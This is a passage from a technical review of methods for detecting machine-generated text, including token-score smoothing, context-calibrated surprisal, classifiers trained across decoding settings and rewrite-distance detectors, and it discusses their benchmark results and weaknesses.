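Several of the same researchers later got much worse results from AdaDetectGPT. In *Learn-to-Distance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained it on some kinds of writing and tested it on others. Its average AUROC was 0.53 for text from GPT-4o and 0.64 for text from Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 0.69 and 0.96 for Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training. A curve fitted to one collection of text may make detection worse on another. However, the numbers may contain a mistake, since another table lists the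 same nine AdaDetectGPT results for news and Wikipedia text.

### Using the neighbouring tokens

Individual token scores are noisy because the generator picks its tokens at random. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) smooth the scores with a three-step method called Markov-informed calibration. It relies on two regularities: neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, and scores fluctuate most at the start of a text. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses the same two regularities.

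1. It turns each token's score into a probability that the token is machine-written.
2. It moves that probability towards those of the two neighbouring tokens, and repeats this several times.
3. It gives the opening tokens less weight, both as neighbours and in the final score.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.4 and both its neighbours have 0.8. If the weight on agreement is 0.5, one round raises the token's probability to 0.69. The method learns only four such weights from labelled texts.

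Wu and colleagues trained the smoothing method on texts by Llama-2-70B from the DetectRL benchmark. It raised the average AUROC of plain log-likelihood over three generators from 0.722 to 0.808. AUROC also rose for the two generators that were not in the training data, from 0.67 to 0.74 for ChatGPT and from 0.71 to 0.81 for Google's PaLM. In a separate test on essays, however, the smoothing lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for one version of ChatGPT from 0.89 to 0.63.

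For log-likelihood, most of the gain came from discounting the opening tokens. Wu and colleagues attribute the unstable openings to the way language models attend to earlier text. A missing prompt could produce the same pattern, because a word like "capybara" is most surprising where it first appears. Discounting the opening may remove part of the prompt gap even when the detector doesn't have the prompt.

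When Wu and colleagues replaced the four weights with a more flexible correction, a three-layer neural network, it generalised worse. The network was sometimes competitive on texts from the generator it was trained on, but its performance fell sharply on texts from other generators.

### Why an average can hide the difference

Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* that averaging over dissimilar contexts is a major cause of failure. An invented example has easy positions, where grammar leaves little choice of the next token, and open positions, where many tokens would fit.

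| Position | Average surprisal, human | Average surprisal, machine | Share of human tokens | Share of machine tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% | 40% |
| Open | 4.0 | 3.6 | 40% | 60% |
| All | 2.68 | 2.64 | 100% | 100% |

The machine text is clearly more predictable at both kinds of position, but it also has more open positions, so the overall averages are almost equal. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox.

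In real texts, the gap between AI and human surprisal also varies with context. Kempton and colleagues sorted positions into 50 groups according to the scoring model's internal state. Overall, the average surprisal was 3.05 for GPT-5.4's tokens and 3.22 for human tokens. In the largest group the gap was much wider, with averages of 1.18 for GPT-5.4 and 1.78 for humans, while in some other groups GPT-5.4's tokens had the higher average. GPT-5.4 wrote about half of the tokens in the largest group, but more than 86% of those in one group of hard-to-predict positions.

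Their correction compares each token with what people and machines usually write in similar places.

1. A small open-weight model, OPT-125M, reads the text and gives the surprisal g of each token.
2. The detector describes the position with 30 numbers, called Z. Of these, 25 summarise the model's internal state and five are the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens.
3. Two small neural networks, one trained on human texts and one on machine texts, each predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the surprisal at such a position.
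4. The detector measures which prediction fits the token better, and adds up the results over the text.

token's contribution = ln P(g | Z, human) − ln P(g | Z, machine)

With normal distributions, and H and M standing for human and machine, this becomes

ln(σ_M / σ_H) + (g − μ_M)² / (2σ_M²) − (g − μ_H)² / (2σ_H²)

A positive total points to a human author. In the invented case, if every standard deviation is 1.5, a token with a surprisal of 1.0 at an easy position contributes −0.13, and one with a surprisal of 3.0 at an open position contributes −0.14. Both count as signs of machine writing, whereas a plain average would treat the second as a sign of human writing. If all tokens were independent, this correction would raise the AUROC for texts of 200 tokens from 0.58 to above 0.99. The actual gain is smaller because real tokens depend on each other.

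For texts by GPT-5.4, calibration raised the AUROC of log-likelihood from 0.56 to 0.92 and that of a token-by-token version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.63 to 0.85. Calibration helped in all 30 combinations of score, generator and dataset that Kempton and colleagues tried.

The comparison favours calibration, because only the calibrated scores were trained on labelled texts from the same generator. DALD, an older method that fine-tunes the scoring model on the same training texts, is a fairer baseline. It reached 0.89 for GPT-5.4, against 0.94 for the best calibrated score, but was ahead for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.96 against 0.94. It was also slightly ahead when the researchers pooled texts from three current models, at 0.92 against 0.90. Much of the advantage over zero-shot scores therefore seems to come from training on text from the generators being tested.

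Calibration helps less on kinds of writing it wasn't trained on. Kempton and colleagues held out each of eight kinds of writing in turn and trained the calibration on the other seven. For GPT-5.4, the average AUROC of calibrated log-likelihood was 0.96 on familiar kinds and 0.84 on the held-out kind. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of machine texts caught fell from 50% to 27%, and this share varied widely between kinds of writing.

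Guo and colleagues found support for the same diagnosis without training anything. Averaging plain log-likelihood over only the least likely tokens of each text raised its AUROC by an average of 24.5 points. The same change added only 4.2 points to Fast-DetectGPT, which already adjusts for context.

Neither result covers a change in temperature. Kempton and colleagues generated their current-model texts with default settings, so the machine network learns the surprisal typical of those settings. If users raise the temperature, the surprisal of machine-written tokens moves towards the human prediction, and their contributions shrink or change sign. The paper leaves altered sampling to *TempTest*, which has the same lead author.

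### Training on one setting or on many

A classifier trained directly on texts can learn to label both very predictable and very garbled texts as machine-written, provided its training data includes both. It therefore doesn't have to rely on machine writing being predictable.

Dubois and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They fine-tuned it on half of their human texts and the matching machine texts from one decoding setting, then tested it on the other half and the matching machine texts from every setting. The table groups similar settings and shows the share of texts labelled correctly.

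| Trained on | T below 1 | T = 1 | T above 1 | Repetition penalty | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 68% | 94% |
| T = 1 | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| T above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 88% | 52% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 96% | 57% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The classifier trained on temperatures above 1 does little better than guessing on temperatures below 1. It probably learned to detect broken words and stray symbols, which low-temperature text doesn't contain. Training on text generated at T = 1 works better, perhaps because that text has milder forms of both problems.

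Training on the mixture brought accuracy to at least 95% for every setting, including those such as T = 0.9, where machine perplexity is close to the human average. The classifier must therefore have used signs other than perplexity. On the same texts, high temperatures and a repetition penalty had reversed the ranking of the zero-shot scores.

The training mixture doesn't need to contain garbled text. When Dubois and colleagues trained only on the settings whose output was closest to human diversity, accuracy still averaged 94%. It dropped to 87% at T = 1.2 and 80% at T = 1.3, but few users would want text generated at those temperatures.

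But the classifier had also learned some features of the human texts. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC news articles in the test with news from another collection, average accuracy fell to 72%. Only the human articles had changed, so the extra errors must be human articles flagged as machine-written. If half of the test texts were human and the classifier still caught about 96% of the machine-written ones, it flagged roughly half of the new human articles. Varying the decoding settings didn't prevent these errors. A broader human sample might have prevented some of them, since only about a tenth of the training texts were news.

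### Comparing a text with its rewrites

Learn-to-Distance trains a different kind of score. A chat model rewrites the text four times, keeping the details, and a fine-tuned copy of that model measures how far each rewrite is from the original:

distance = |log-perplexity of the text − log-perplexity of the rewrite|

The detector averages the four distances and labels the text machine-written if the result is small. During training, it adjusts the measuring model so that human texts end up far from their rewrites and machine texts end up close to them. If a human text has a log-perplexity of 2.9 and its rewrites average 2.2, the distance is about 0.7. A machine text at 2.3 with rewrites at 2.2 has a distance of about 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

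This design should reduce the effect of a hidden prompt. A rewrite about an astrophysicist capybara still mentions the capybara, so the unusual subject raises both log-perplexities and its effect mostly cancels out. Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that the method withstands unknown prompts. The proof assumes that a model's texts stay within one region of possible texts whatever the prompt, and that rewriting barely moves them, so it doesn't cover prompts that take a model outside that region.

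One study generated texts at temperatures of 0.01, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. It trained detectors on the texts from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 and tested them on texts from the other three temperatures, then swapped the two sets. The AUROC was nearly the same as when the training and test temperatures matched.

This is encouraging for ordinary chat use, but the test was mild. Both training sets already mix low and fairly high temperatures, so the detector never had to generalize from text generated only at 0.2 to text generated at 1.0. The researchers didn't test temperatures above 1.0, where perplexity changes fastest in base models. They also measured only AUROC, so it is unknown whether a fixed threshold would stay accurate.

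The detector performed well when given only the generated text, without the prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote, polished or expanded human news, stories and Wikipedia text at a temperature of 0.8, sometimes in a requested style. Across the 27 combinations of model, task and text type, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.94, while plain log-likelihood ranged from 0.50 to 0.81. Without fine-tuning, the same distance gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.89, so training matters more here than rewriting does.

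The weak results in the paper may look better than they should. Apart from two zeros that are probably missing values, none of its AUROCs is below 0.5, even for detectors that barely work. This suggests that the researchers reversed a detector's scores whenever that raised the AUROC, which a detector in use can't do.

Hiding the prompt from a detector also doesn't test it on a new kind of prompt. To test on news, Zhou and colleagues trained on the stories and Wikipedia text, but apparently used the same three kinds of request. A stricter test would train on rewriting and polishing, then test on expansion. Another of their experiments used more varied material, with 21 kinds of writing. They trained on about half of them and tested on the rest, using different GPT models for training and testing. The average AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.95, and the lowest, for medical text, was 0.83.

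### What a classifier can learn by mistake

A classifier trained on text from only a few prompts can learn clues that have little to do with machine authorship. If every machine essay answers the same plain instruction, the essays' typical opening or vocabulary level may be enough to distinguish them from human essays. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI-Generated Text Detection* (2024) calls these clues prompt-specific shortcuts. They would help explain why adding a single requirement to Koike and colleagues' essay prompts could mislead a trained classifier.

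Perplexity can also be such a shortcut. If all the machine texts in a training set come from cautious decoding settings, predictability separates them well from human writing, and training does little to make the classifier use other features. The MAGE benchmark paper reports that trained classifiers rely on perplexity and tend to mistake predictable human texts for machine writing. A classifier that relies on perplexity has the same weakness as a perplexity threshold, but nobody can see or reset its threshold.

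Doughman, Afzal and colleagues report in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* that classifiers are also highly sensitive to changes in style and differences in text complexity. The human-written training data matters here as much as the machine-generated data. False positives from Kirichenko's classifier rose sharply when its training data left out search-optimised web copy.

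One response is to train on much more varied text. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) combined four public benchmarks, including RAID, which covers several decoding settings, with some texts of their own. The resulting training set had 1.55 million texts, half of them human-written. They chose one threshold on validation data and kept it for every later test except those on RAID, which has its own rules for thresholds. On the HC3 Plus and MAGE benchmarks, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of human and machine texts labelled correctly) was 93%.

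That is a much better result for a fixed threshold than any perplexity score achieved on several collections at once. However, both benchmarks also supplied training texts, so the test doesn't show how well the threshold would work on an unfamiliar source. The machine texts are also old, since the public benchmarks use generators from 2023 or earlier and only 43,059 of the training texts, under 3%, come from the part of the collection that adds newer generators.

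Mady and colleagues also tried giving the classifier ready-made measurements alongside the text, including some based on word probabilities. The measurements made no difference on familiar kinds of text and lowered accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so the final detector doesn't use them.
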